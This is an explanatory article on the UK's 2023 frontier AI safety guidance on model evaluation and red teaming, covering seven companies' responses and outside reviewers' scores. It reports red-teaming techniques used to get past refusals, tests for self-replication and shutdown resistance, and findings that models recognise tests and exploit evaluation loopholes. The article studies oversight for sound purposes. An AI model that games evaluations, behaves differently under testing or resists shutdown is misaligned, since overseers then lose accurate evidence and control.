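# "Model evaluations and red teaming" in the UK's 2023 Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety

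## What the document recommended

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is a list of safety practices for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it on 27 October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The department uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

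The list accompanied a request. On 4 September the UK government had set five objectives for the summit, one of which concerned the measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. That month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, according to the press release issued with the list, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Seven companies did so, and the department showed them the list before it came out. The UK government had asked for policies in nine areas, which are also the list's nine processes:

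1. Responsible capability scaling, a framework for managing risk as models grow more capable
2. Model evaluations and red teaming
3. Model reporting and information sharing
4. Security controls, including for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
5. A reporting structure for vulnerabilities
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material
7. Research on the risks that AI poses
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse
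9. Controls and audits of training data

The listed practices are not binding. The department called the list a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations", left each company to judge what applied to it, and warned that some practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. The wording can obscure this because many practices are written as instructions ("Give external evaluators sufficient time"), though the sentences beneath them use "could" and "may".

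Many leading companies had already accepted processes 2 to 7 in some form in July 2023, when the Biden administration secured the voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their first commitment was to internal and external red teaming of major new models, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to draw on independent experts, but the text does not specify what those experts would receive. In PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the Associated Press noted that some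 of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing. The British text goes much further on this point than on any other part of testing.

### Two kinds of test

The department used "model evaluation" to mean a test that gives a quantitative, easily replicable measurement of a model's capabilities or other traits. The usual example is a benchmark, in which testers put the same questions to every model and compare the scores. Red teaming means looking at a system as an adversary would, to learn how someone could compromise or misuse it.

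Benchmarks and red teaming produce different sorts of evidence. A benchmark score lets evaluators compare this year's model with last year's, but it covers only the questions that somebody thought to write down. A red team can follow whatever looks promising. If it extracts dangerous help from a model, it has found a real weakness, but it may also miss weaknesses and find nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red teaming is effective in practice at finding vulnerabilities, but that red teams sometimes fail to find them.

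The White House counted red teaming as one kind of evaluation, while the British department called it an "alternative approach". The department's advice on outside testing refers almost entirely to "evaluators", though one of its examples concerns a red team. It seems safe to read that advice as covering both evaluation and red teaming.

### What to test for

The department grouped its advice on testing into four practices. The first is for developers to test for dangerous capabilities, lack of controllability, societal harms and weak system security.

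A dangerous capability is one that could cause substantial harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. The department gave three examples:

- offensive cyber skills, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw
- deception and manipulation, such as lying effectively or persuading people to take costly actions
- help with developing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons

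The July red-teaming commitment does not include deception. The department's section on societal harms dealt mainly with bias and discrimination, and cautioned that people interpret "bias" differently in different contexts. The document has only one line on system security, which refers the reader to the chapter on security controls.

The department defined a controllability problem as a model's propensity to apply its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. (A footnote gives "alignment" and "steerability" as other names for controllability.) The one example is autonomous replication and adaptation, which the department described as "capabilities that could allow a model to copy and run itself" on other computers. This example doesn't quite fit the definition, because a model might be able to copy itself when told to but never do so unprompted.

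Five months earlier, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had separated what a model is capable of from what it is inclined to do, and listed "self-proliferation" among the capabilities. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the research groups that the department thanks in its acknowledgements, and their paper anticipates much of the British text. For inclination, they suggested testing, for example, whether a model resists being shut down, seeks power, or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it. They expected these tests to be the hardest to build, because the tester needs assurance about behaviour across a very wide range of settings. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

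The department's example, a test of whether a model can copy itself, has some merit. A model that cannot copy itself poses less of a control problem whatever its inclinations, and replication is much easier to test than disposition. But a developer could run this test and report it under controllability without learning anything about whether the model does what people want.

The section's final recommendation is to have a process for responding to evaluation results. Depending on the results, this process would probably draw on other sections of the document, such as those on misuse and information sharing.

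### When to test

The second practice is to test a model throughout its life. The department's reason is that developers often discover what a system can do only after release, when millions of people are using it and other companies have built products on it.

The document recommended that developers test predecessor or comparable models before training a new one, to see how properties such as dangerous capabilities change with size. During training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), developers should test the model at checkpoints fixed in advance. These tests can reveal undesirable properties and errors in the earlier predictions, and the developer can then pause or adjust the training. Shevlane and colleagues gave another reason for testing midway: if the developer has fine-tuned the model for safety by the end of a long process, the final results may reveal little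 about the underlying model. They also noted that forecasts from smaller models are limited because some capabilities emerge only at greater scale.

The department recommended "extensive pre-deployment evaluations" after training to inform whether and how to release the model. Their intensity should be proportional to the risk, given the model's capabilities, novelty, expected uses and the number of people it will affect. This principle is sensible but partly circular, because a developer needs test results to know how capable the model is, and so how much testing it requires. Results from the model's predecessors help developers estimate this.

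Proportionality also does not ensure quality. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which discusses a series of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, starts from how much a test reveals about the risk in question. Its criteria include whether a test is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. A developer could run fifty tests that meet none of these criteria. The 2023 text has no comparable criteria.

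The document recommended that developers test a model again at regular intervals after release, especially when a change such as a major update has made earlier results obsolete. If the results are bad, the developer might strengthen safeguards, temporarily limit access or withdraw the release. The department also wanted developers to require each organisation that deploys their models to test them in its own context, and to give deployers the information and data they need for those tests.

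### Letting outsiders in

The third practice is to allow independent, external evaluators to test models, especially before release. The department said this would bring in outside expertise, put more "eyes on the problem", and increase accountability. Testing before release matters because some release decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are irreversible.

The department suggested that confidentiality agreements could protect commercial information, and that tests that involve national security might need a secure environment and officials with clearance. It then set out eight conditions for outside testing.

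| Condition | Reason given | Limits attached |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and expertise | Fewer conflicts of interest encourage independent judgement; a model needs experts on subjects from fairness to psychological harm to catastrophic risk | Independence "as far as practically possible" |
| Safeguards against leaks | Evaluators who download a model to their own hardware raise the chance of theft or leakage | Access only through an interface unless security is adequate; possibly identity checks or watermarked copies |
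| Sufficient time | Riskier or more complex models may take longer to evaluate | None, and no figure |
| Secure fine-tuning | Evaluators cannot otherwise fully assess the risks of a model spreading widely | The developer may have to provide infrastructure |
| Versions without safety mitigations | These show the risks if users get round the safeguards, or strip them from an open, leaked or stolen model | "Where possible" |
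| Model families and internal metrics | Comparing models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size or training data, helps to forecast capabilities and risks | None |
| All components of the deployed system | A red team cannot find every flaw in the defences without testing every part, including filters and plug-ins | "Where possible", and weighed against the need to protect information that would help people bypass the defences |
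| Freedom to share results | Governments, regulators, users and other developers can make informed decisions | Excludes proprietary information, and information that could cause substantial harm or damage competition |

The conditions on fine-tuning and on missing safeguards are the most demanding for a company. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator who sees only the public version and gets a refusal learns that the refusal works against that attempt. The test doesn't show what dangerous knowledge the model has, which is what matters if somebody steals the weights or finds a reliable way past the refusals.

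These two conditions conflict with the one on leaks, because a model without safeguards is the most dangerous version to leak. The department's solution was hosted access, in which the evaluator uses an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines, and fine-tunes it on secure infrastructure. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations eventually to examine how models produce their behaviour internally, but an ordinary API does not allow this, and none of the eight conditions mentions it.

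The department was vaguer than it needed to be about how long testing should last. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that industry standards or regulation could require a minimum period for testing before release, including a minimum for outside testers. The British document sets no minimum, so two days and two months could both count as "sufficient". It also doesn't list approved evaluators or give a procedure for approving them. That omission is easier to excuse, since the department described the market for third-party audits as nascent.

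### Improving the tests

The fourth practice is to support the science of evaluation. The department acknowledged that many properties of models had no accepted test and that it was unclear "how reliable or predictive current evaluation methods are". It said companies could develop methods themselves or help others do so, for instance by providing infrastructure. It also said they should share what they develop unless sharing might do harm, as it could with a technique for drawing out a dangerous capability.

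Shevlane and colleagues listed more things to be careful with. Another developer could train a model on published test questions about dangerous skills, and so teach it those skills. Published questions can also accidentally end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test. They therefore suggested keeping some tests private. The department did not give these reasons for secrecy.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a model might behave well because it recognised a test, but the department's chapter on evaluation does not address that possibility.

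### An illustration: biological weapons

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer wants to know whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff work with biologists to write 200 questions in which a user asks for help with a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The department uses troubleshooting as its example of this kind of help.

Before training, the developer's staff put the questions to three earlier models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before. The models get 20, 35 and 50 per cent right. The new model will use ten times as much computing power as the third, so the staff forecast a score of 65 per cent. Halfway through training, at a checkpoint chosen in advance, it already scores 66 per cent. Because the forecast was too low, the developer has to decide whether to pause, change the training data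 or carry on.

After training, the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the score drops to 4 per cent. That score mostly measures refusals, so the staff also test the version from before the fine-tuning, and a red team of biologists tries to talk the finished model past its refusals. They would also want to know whether the answers add anything to what a determined person could find online. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely include that comparison, and the exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone checks whether a user could act on it. A trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine would better measure how much the model helps, but the 2023 text does not recommend one.

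Once the model is public, the staff repeat the tests every few months, and again when the developer connects the model to a new research tool. A drug company that builds the model into its laboratory software runs its own tests, using information from the developer.

If a developer follows the document's recommendations when testing a model for biosecurity risks, external evaluators test the model before release. They have expertise in biosecurity and no stake in the launch, and some are officials with security clearance because the subject touches on national security. They use the model through an API, without receiving a copy. The developer gives them a version without refusals and lets them fine-tune it on biology papers, which shows what someone who stole the model could do. It also gives them three earlier models and its own test scores so that they can check its forecast of the new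 model's capabilities. The evaluators also test the content filter and web-browsing tool that will be used with the model. They are given enough time for this work, though the document doesn't specify how long. They then publish their conclusion but withhold the prompts that produced dangerous answers.

They may conclude that they cannot rule out meaningful help to a novice. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies were in this position in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards.

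### Who decides what a result means

The chapter on evaluation sets no pass mark for such a case. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an indefinite pause on progress towards human-level AI, raised the general problem within days of the document's publication, in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He thought evaluations were "at least harmless" and sometimes useful, but considered what to do when one indicates danger an important open question.

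The department covered how companies should act on evaluation results under a different process, responsible capability scaling. It advised them to set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to specific protective measures at each one, and prepare to pause training or restrict access if a model reaches a threshold before the measures are in place. Each threshold should rest on observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree whether the model had met it. Companies could add lower "buffer" thresholds so that they act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Companies need evaluation results for this process, but the department advised them not to rely on predefined tests alone and to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well.

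The result of a biological-weapons evaluation would go to whoever runs the developer's scaling policy and be compared with a threshold the developer wrote. The department wanted companies to consult governments and other outsiders on thresholds, and to tell governments when a model met one, but it gave no numerical thresholds. Its sample objective is to avoid deploying a system that "significantly increases" the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, and the company decides what counts as significant.

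The best argument against setting an official pass mark is that the tests are immature. A pass mark on a test that may not measure the risk would give false comfort, and Shevlane and colleagues list overtrust in evaluations among the approach's limitations. The argument for an official mark is that a company that sets its own has an incentive to choose one its model will meet. Setting the threshold beforehand helps only if outsiders can see it and the company does not change it. Soares wanted a stronger check, with a panel of independent actuaries assessing the risk each company poses, and called the lack of independent risk assessments a glaring omission. The department did recommend external verification of scaling policies. But an outside evaluator who tests a model, or an auditor who checks that a company followed its own policy, does not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

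Later practice developed mostly around the scaling process. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many developers agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises the thinking on how to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies, most of which compare evaluation results with capability thresholds.

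In February 2024, UK ministers promised to update *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) by the end of that year, in a consultation response titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The guide's web page lists no updates since its original publication on 27 October 2023.

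## What the companies said they did

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each published an answer to the UK government's request. All seven described how they tested their models, and a few reported results. But they were answering a questionnaire, and at least six had finished before the government published its list of practices, so a company that didn't mention a practice had not necessarily declined to follow it.

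### Timing

Anthropic answered the September request in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The UK government published its list on 27 October, and its press release of that date names six companies that published their responses the same day. Inflection is not among them. The archived copy of its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, so Inflection may have been the only company to see the published list before it answered.

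The other six knew something of the list, because the UK government had worked with companies while drawing it up. But they had to answer a set of questions, which Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) appears to reproduce. The question on evaluation is about the steps a company takes to gauge its models' capabilities and limitations, and their potential for harm in real-world settings. It does not cover whether outsiders test the models, or on what terms. Only the question on research mentions giving outside researchers access to models, as one kind of support that a company might provide.

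The White House commitments of July also influenced the answers. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) marks where it overlaps with them, and several other companies in effect wrote a progress report on them. The July commitment on red teaming left out deception and manipulation, which may explain why no company's section on evaluation reports a finished test for either. OpenAI's work on phishing comes closest.

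### Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication

The most detailed results are for GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested before it signed the July commitments. OpenAI (2023) named four subjects for its outside red-teamers: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. It reported findings on all except tool use.

For weapons, the red-teamers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 reduced research time, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire such a weapon. It saw the main danger as the model's ability to find public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert.

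Such comparisons are rare, so OpenAI deserves some credit for making one. However, it did not say how many testers or questions it used, how it judged accuracy, or how much time GPT-4 usually saved. The "several hours" GPT-4 saved in "some cases" could refer to only two questions out of fifty. OpenAI also drew a conclusion about non-experts without saying that any had taken part.

OpenAI hired outside security experts to test whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks. They found that it could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough for the model to process at once, but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Other red-teamers tested it on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. GPT-4 did poorly at listing targets, but it drafted realistic messages when the tester supplied background on the victim. OpenAI then trained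 the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring. This is the clearest account in the seven answers of what a test found and what the company changed as a result.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI gave ARC early access for this. Early versions of the model failed at the task, and ARC concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to replicate itself. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI did not say whether ARC repeated them on the version released to the public. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says that ARC also evaluated Anthropic's systems, but it gives no results. Both companies described tests of what a model could do, but neither reported testing whether a model would try to copy itself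 without being asked.

OpenAI also tested DALL-E 3, its image generator, for diagrams and visual instructions that might help someone make or obtain these weapons. The red-teamers found minimal risk because the model was inaccurate on these subjects and refused some requests, and an attacker would still need materials.

The other companies wrote much less about weapons. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) has one sentence on whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It says the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". Meta did not say what the testers asked, or what made a finding marginal. The mitigation is also less effective for Llama 2, the language model Meta had just launched, than it would be for GPT-4, because users could download Llama 2 and retrain it.

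Amazon assessed whether its Titan language models added safety risk beyond what a malicious person could do with the internet alone, and found that they did not. OpenAI used a similar comparison. Amazon's finding may well be right, since Titan was less capable than GPT-4, but Amazon described no experiment. GPT-4 looks more dangerous than Titan in the companies' accounts partly because OpenAI published what its testers found.

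Anthropic had contracted a third party to evaluate its model for misuse relevant to national security. It did not identify the contractor, specify the kind of misuse or report the outcome. Inflection mentioned work to assess whether its models posed a biosecurity risk but reported no result. It described wider work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "now underway".

Google DeepMind was further behind. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), it said it had tests for dangerous content but was still "scoping" its tests of dangerous capabilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and self-replication. It thought its new methods for managing such risks were unlikely to be necessary for the models of the day. This is a little surprising, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 on most of the same subjects, and Google DeepMind's own researchers had helped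 write the paper by Shevlane and colleagues that called for such tests five months earlier.

### Harms in ordinary use

Companies had more experience of testing for bias, offensive content and bad advice. For Llama 2, Meta used employees, contract workers and outside vendors as red-teamers. They tried to get the model to help with crime, produce hateful or harmful content, and give unqualified medical, legal or financial advice, using misspellings, false premises, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. Meta referred readers to its technical paper on Llama 2 for details, so this part of its answer is easier to check than its sentence on weapons.

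Microsoft asked the government to read its answer together with OpenAI's, because OpenAI supplied its frontier models. Microsoft's own testing dealt mostly with products, and it gave the example of Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran partly on GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the underlying model. A multidisciplinary team then attacked the whole application in repeated rounds before a limited release, while other testers used it normally to see what might go wrong without an attacker. After release, Microsoft continued the red teaming and took new measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

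Microsoft also explained why it needed both red teaming and measurement. Red-teamers discover that a failure is possible, and measurement shows how common it is and whether a safeguard reduces it. One of Microsoft's metrics is "groundedness", the share of a model's claims that the supplied source text supports. A true statement counts as ungrounded if the source does not support it. Microsoft's red-teamers tried each attack several times because a model may give different replies to the same prompt. Microsoft reported no scores for Bing Chat.

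Amazon listed about ten risks for which it tested Titan, including fairness, privacy, "controllability" and "alignment". It did not define the last two or describe a test for either. It also listed testing "options", such as automated red teaming and public benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which Amazon had used on which model.

Inflection, which made a companion chatbot, had asked mental health professionals to check how its models handled sensitive conversations. Its in-house safety team could block a launch if a model failed the company's standards. Inflection did not publish those standards in its answer or say whether the team had ever blocked one.

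### Forecasts and checkpoints

Most of the companies said they tested their systems before release and did some form of monitoring afterwards. Often this meant looking for misuse by customers, which can miss a capability that no customer has yet abused. Amazon and Microsoft said more clearly that they kept testing the systems themselves after release.

Forecasting was rarer. No company reported, in its section on evaluation, using smaller or earlier models to predict what the next one could do. In its section on scaling, Google DeepMind said it was "exploring" a process for this. Before training, staff would put a new model into a risk category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models, with a margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not far exceeding the projection. After training, they would apply the safeguards for that category, which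 only a committee of experts could relax. This design is close to what the government recommended, but Google DeepMind did not claim to have used it.

### Who the outsiders were

Every company except Microsoft said that outsiders had tested its models, and Microsoft could cite OpenAI's testers. These outsiders varied widely. ARC was a non-profit with its own research interest in dangerous capabilities. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which had evaluated Anthropic's models, is an academic project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. Most of the others were vendors and specialists whom the developer had chosen and, in many cases, paid. That is a reasonable way to buy expertise, but a vendor who wants another contract has some reason to soften its criticism.

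Meta and Google DeepMind also cited a public event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. More than 2,500 hackers tried to make models from several companies produce misinformation, security flaws and other undesirable output. Meta had already released Llama 2 in July, so the findings came too late to affect that decision. Such an event is also better suited to finding ways round a model's refusals than to measuring whether the model could help a competent biologist.

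Microsoft was still building the capacity for independent experts to red-team powerful new models that it might train itself. Those tests would cover biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its own AI Red Team, founded in 2018, had grown. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* describes how the team built on OpenAI's testing of DALL-E 3 to test Bing Image Creator. Microsoft called the team independent because it sits outside the product groups, and Inflection used the same word for its in-house safety team, though the government's third practice concerns people who do not work for the developer.

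### Why evaluation is hard

Anthropic stressed that robust evaluations are difficult to build, and pointed to a post it had published on the subject that month. It had also released a red-teaming dataset, which others had downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. It wanted more funding for the US standards agency NIST to work on testing.

Google DeepMind gave the best explanation of the difficulty. It warned against treating evaluations as a failsafe, for several reasons:

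- Capabilities at the frontier can increase quickly, so a set of tests may soon be out of date.
- A concept such as bias has many possible tests, and they need not agree.
- Someone has to decide what score is safe enough for release. Google DeepMind called this a normative decision that needs a legitimate process.
- Developers may start to optimise for a test, after which a good score means less. This is a form of Goodhart's law.
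- Models differ in features such as how much text they can read at once, which makes it hard to give them all the same test.
- Practical and legal obstacles prevent some realistic trials, for example in a biology laboratory.

The point about safe scores is the most awkward for a developer because it implies that a company should not decide alone which scores are safe. In the same answer, Google DeepMind described an internal council of senior leaders that recommends whether a model should go ahead.

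The table sorts what the companies wrote about each of the government's four practices. "Done" means a company reported the work as finished or routine, "planned" means it was preparing the work or had only begun it, and "support" means it endorsed an idea or joined a wider effort.

| Company | Testing for several kinds of risk | Testing throughout a model's life | Outside evaluators | Science of evaluation |
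|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Done: broad tests of Titan; no weapons test described | Done: during development, before and after release | Done: red-team vendors | Support: shared definitions of "capability" |
| Anthropic | Done: self-replication; misuse relevant to national security | Not described in its evaluation answer | Done: ARC, HELM, a contractor | Done: research and data. Support: NIST funding |
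| Google DeepMind | Done: bias, child safety, dangerous content. Planned: dangerous capabilities | Done: checkpoints. Planned: forecasts before training | Done: DEF CON, unnamed evaluators. Planned: wider access to one model | Done: research. Support: common standards |
| Inflection | Done: harmful, hateful and explicit output. Planned: biological and other weapons | Done: before launch, with periodic reviews afterwards | Done: mental health professionals. Planned: more specialists | Support: an international panel on AI safety |
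| Meta | Done: crime, hate, bad advice, weapons | Done: before release, with user reports afterwards | Done: vendors, DEF CON | Done: paper on Llama 2's safety tests |
| Microsoft | Done: security, privacy, harmful content. Planned: biosecurity, cyber capabilities | Done: before and after Bing Chat's release | Planned: independent experts for its own models | Done: measurement tools for developers |
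| OpenAI | Done: weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication | Done: before release, with misuse monitoring afterwards | Done: ARC, hired experts. Planned: a standing network of red-teamers | Support: a channel for developers to share dangerous findings |

### The terms of access

The companies said very little about the government's eight conditions for outside testing. They addressed the condition on leaks most fully, probably because preventing leaks also serves their commercial interests. OpenAI, for example, gave third parties access to its most capable models only through an interface, and shared the weights with nobody but Microsoft.

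In six full answers and Anthropic's answer on evaluation, no company promised evaluators a minimum period for their work, the ability to fine-tune a model, or the right to publish their findings. Nor did any offer evaluators a family of related models with the developer's internal metrics. OpenAI wrote that ARC had "early access", but did not say for how long or whether the early versions lacked safeguards. Google DeepMind was giving "structured access" to one leading model, but did not specify what this allowed. Outsiders who reported flaws for a reward used Google's products as ordinary users do, with their own resources.

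Some customers could do more with a model than any evaluator was promised. Amazon let customers make a private copy of a base model and train it further on their own data, but did not mention offering this to safety testers. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, take as long as they liked and publish the results. Meta therefore met several of the conditions by default, but only after it had released the weights and could no longer take them back.

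Nobody seems to have asked about these terms, so the companies were not refusing them. OpenAI's outside testers may have had more time and freedom than its answer suggests. But several companies wrote about their outside testers without being asked, and a company with generous terms could easily have mentioned them.

### Taking the companies' word

Matthew Gray, who reviewed the companies' answers for MIRI, found that there was often little to evaluate unless a company disputed the question or wrote something plainly foolish. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and he could not tell what to conclude from the difference. He thought a proper assessment would need the companies' track records. His co-author, Soares, went further and said that what matters is how companies behave.

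OpenAI reported that GPT-4 saved time on weapons research, and Google DeepMind admitted that its tests for dangerous capabilities were unfinished. Neither company had much to gain by saying so, which makes the admissions more credible than Meta's "marginal" findings or Amazon's finding of no added risk. Those findings were easy to claim and came with no evidence. Microsoft, Inflection and Google DeepMind also announced further tests for dangerous capabilities. These plans are useful because outsiders can later check whether the companies carried them out, though none gave a date.

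OpenAI must also have edited its answer after publishing it. On 31 October, MIRI quoted a sentence in which OpenAI called its forthcoming policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but the same sentence in the archived copy has "Preparedness Framework". Gray also wrote that Microsoft never brought up biological risks, yet the archived copy of Microsoft's answer mentions biosecurity in the passage on planned external testing. Gray may have missed it, or Microsoft may have added it before the archive collected its copy in October 2024.

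Testing one model does not commit a company to testing the next one in the same way. OpenAI wrote that it evaluates each major new model for safety, including by red teaming, but it did not specify what the tests cover or who runs them. It did not promise to invite ARC back to test GPT-4's successor.

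## How outside reviewers scored the answers

By 31 October 2023, four days after the government published its list, 15 researchers had marked the companies' answers against it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published the results through the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They found that no company met every practice. The total scores are a fair summary of how closely each written policy matched the list, but they contain almost no information about model testing.

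### The Leverhulme Centre's review

The nine processes divide into 42 practices. For each one, the reviewers gave a company 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" did and 0 if it failed, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked every score. The reviewers included AI safety researchers, forecasters, regulation specialists and people who work on language model security. Nine signed the article and the others stayed anonymous.

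The reviewers scored the six companies that had published their answers by 27 October, which left out Inflection. The points in the table are whole numbers converted back from the published percentages.

| Company | Score | Points | Grade | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
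| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling: referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Capability scaling: policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting: no mention of model cards, no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

OpenAI finished about one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and would have tied with both if the reviewers had changed one of its "maybe" ratings to "meets".

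The review's headline finding was that no company met more than 82 per cent of best practices, but that figure is the share of points scored, not of practices met. Anthropic could have reached its 69 points by clearly meeting 34 practices and "maybe" meeting one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 and "maybe" meeting the other 15. A company that "maybe" met every practice would score 50 per cent, slightly more than Meta did.

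The reviewers also called the list "best practice". The UK government said in its press release that best practices for frontier AI safety had not yet been established, and the list itself explicitly avoids endorsing any particular combination of policies. A company that rejected a practice for a good reason would lose the same 2 points as one that had never considered it.

Companies also lost points for topics they didn't address, although most had answered a different set of questions before the list came out. Anthropic lost most heavily on training data, and the reviewers thought this was because it had taken the question to be about users' data. It may have audited its training data carefully without writing about it.

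### Eight points out of 84

The chapter on evaluation and red teaming has four practices, which account for 8 of the 84 points, or 9.5 per cent. A company that failed all four and did everything else perfectly would score 76 out of 84, or 90 per cent, which is an A on the review's scale.

Security has eight practices, so it counts twice as much as testing. This weighting seems unintended, since the UK government had not listed its processes in order of importance and the weights depend on how many headings each chapter had.

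External evaluation is a single practice worth 2 points, which cover all eight access conditions, from sufficient time to the freedom to share results. A company that gave outsiders no access to its models could still score 98 per cent. Conducting research to advance AI safety is also worth 2 points. All six companies met that practice, and the reviewers suspected that the government had written it too broadly.

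The published article does not give the scores for the four evaluation practices, which were in an accompanying spreadsheet. Readers cannot work them out from the totals either, because even Anthropic's 69 points could arithmetically include any testing score from 0 to 8.

The article's comments on each company don't mention any points lost on evaluation. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta lost the most points in categories worth 12 to 16 points, so a poor result on testing could easily have gone unmentioned. The article's closest remarks to outside testing are that Amazon had not committed to third-party audits and that Anthropic needed to share more with external auditors.

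Later scorecards assess testing separately from other safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has an indicator for it, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads on risk assessment, partly because it works with a diverse set of outside testers. But Anthropic came first overall with a C+ and OpenAI got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). So the company with the best overall grade was probably not the best at testing.

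### Three rankings

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of MIRI ranked the same six companies and listed their rankings alongside the Leverhulme Centre's. In the table, ">" means better than, ">>" means much better than, and "≈" means about equal to.

| Reviewer | Question | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | Does the policy match the government's list? | Anthropic >> Google DeepMind ≈ Microsoft ≈ OpenAI >> Amazon >> Meta |
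| Soares | Is the policy adequate to the danger, judging from a skim and what he knew of the company? | Anthropic > OpenAI >> Google DeepMind > Microsoft >> Amazon >> Meta |
| Gray | Is the policy any good, judging from a closer reading and the company's other statements? | OpenAI ≈ Anthropic >> Google DeepMind >> Microsoft > Amazon >> Meta |

All three put Amazon fifth and Meta last. They disagreed mainly about OpenAI, which lost points on the checklist because its scaling policy was unfinished. Gray thought OpenAI's plan was wildly unrealistic, but gave it credit for acknowledging how hard it would be to control very capable systems and for making a checkable prediction.

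Neither MIRI ranking depended much on testing. Soares leaned towards Anthropic because, in its scaling policy, the company took a more dangerous future class of model more seriously. Gray thought the choice between the top two would depend on the policy that OpenAI had yet to publish. But he found Google DeepMind's answers as good as or better than Microsoft's on all nine processes, including evaluation. Soares had put Microsoft ahead of Google DeepMind in a draft, and Gray persuaded him to switch them.

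Soares found none of the policies adequate and would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". This is compatible with Anthropic's B from the Leverhulme Centre, because a company can adopt most of the practices on a list and still be unsafe if the list is too short or the problem too hard.

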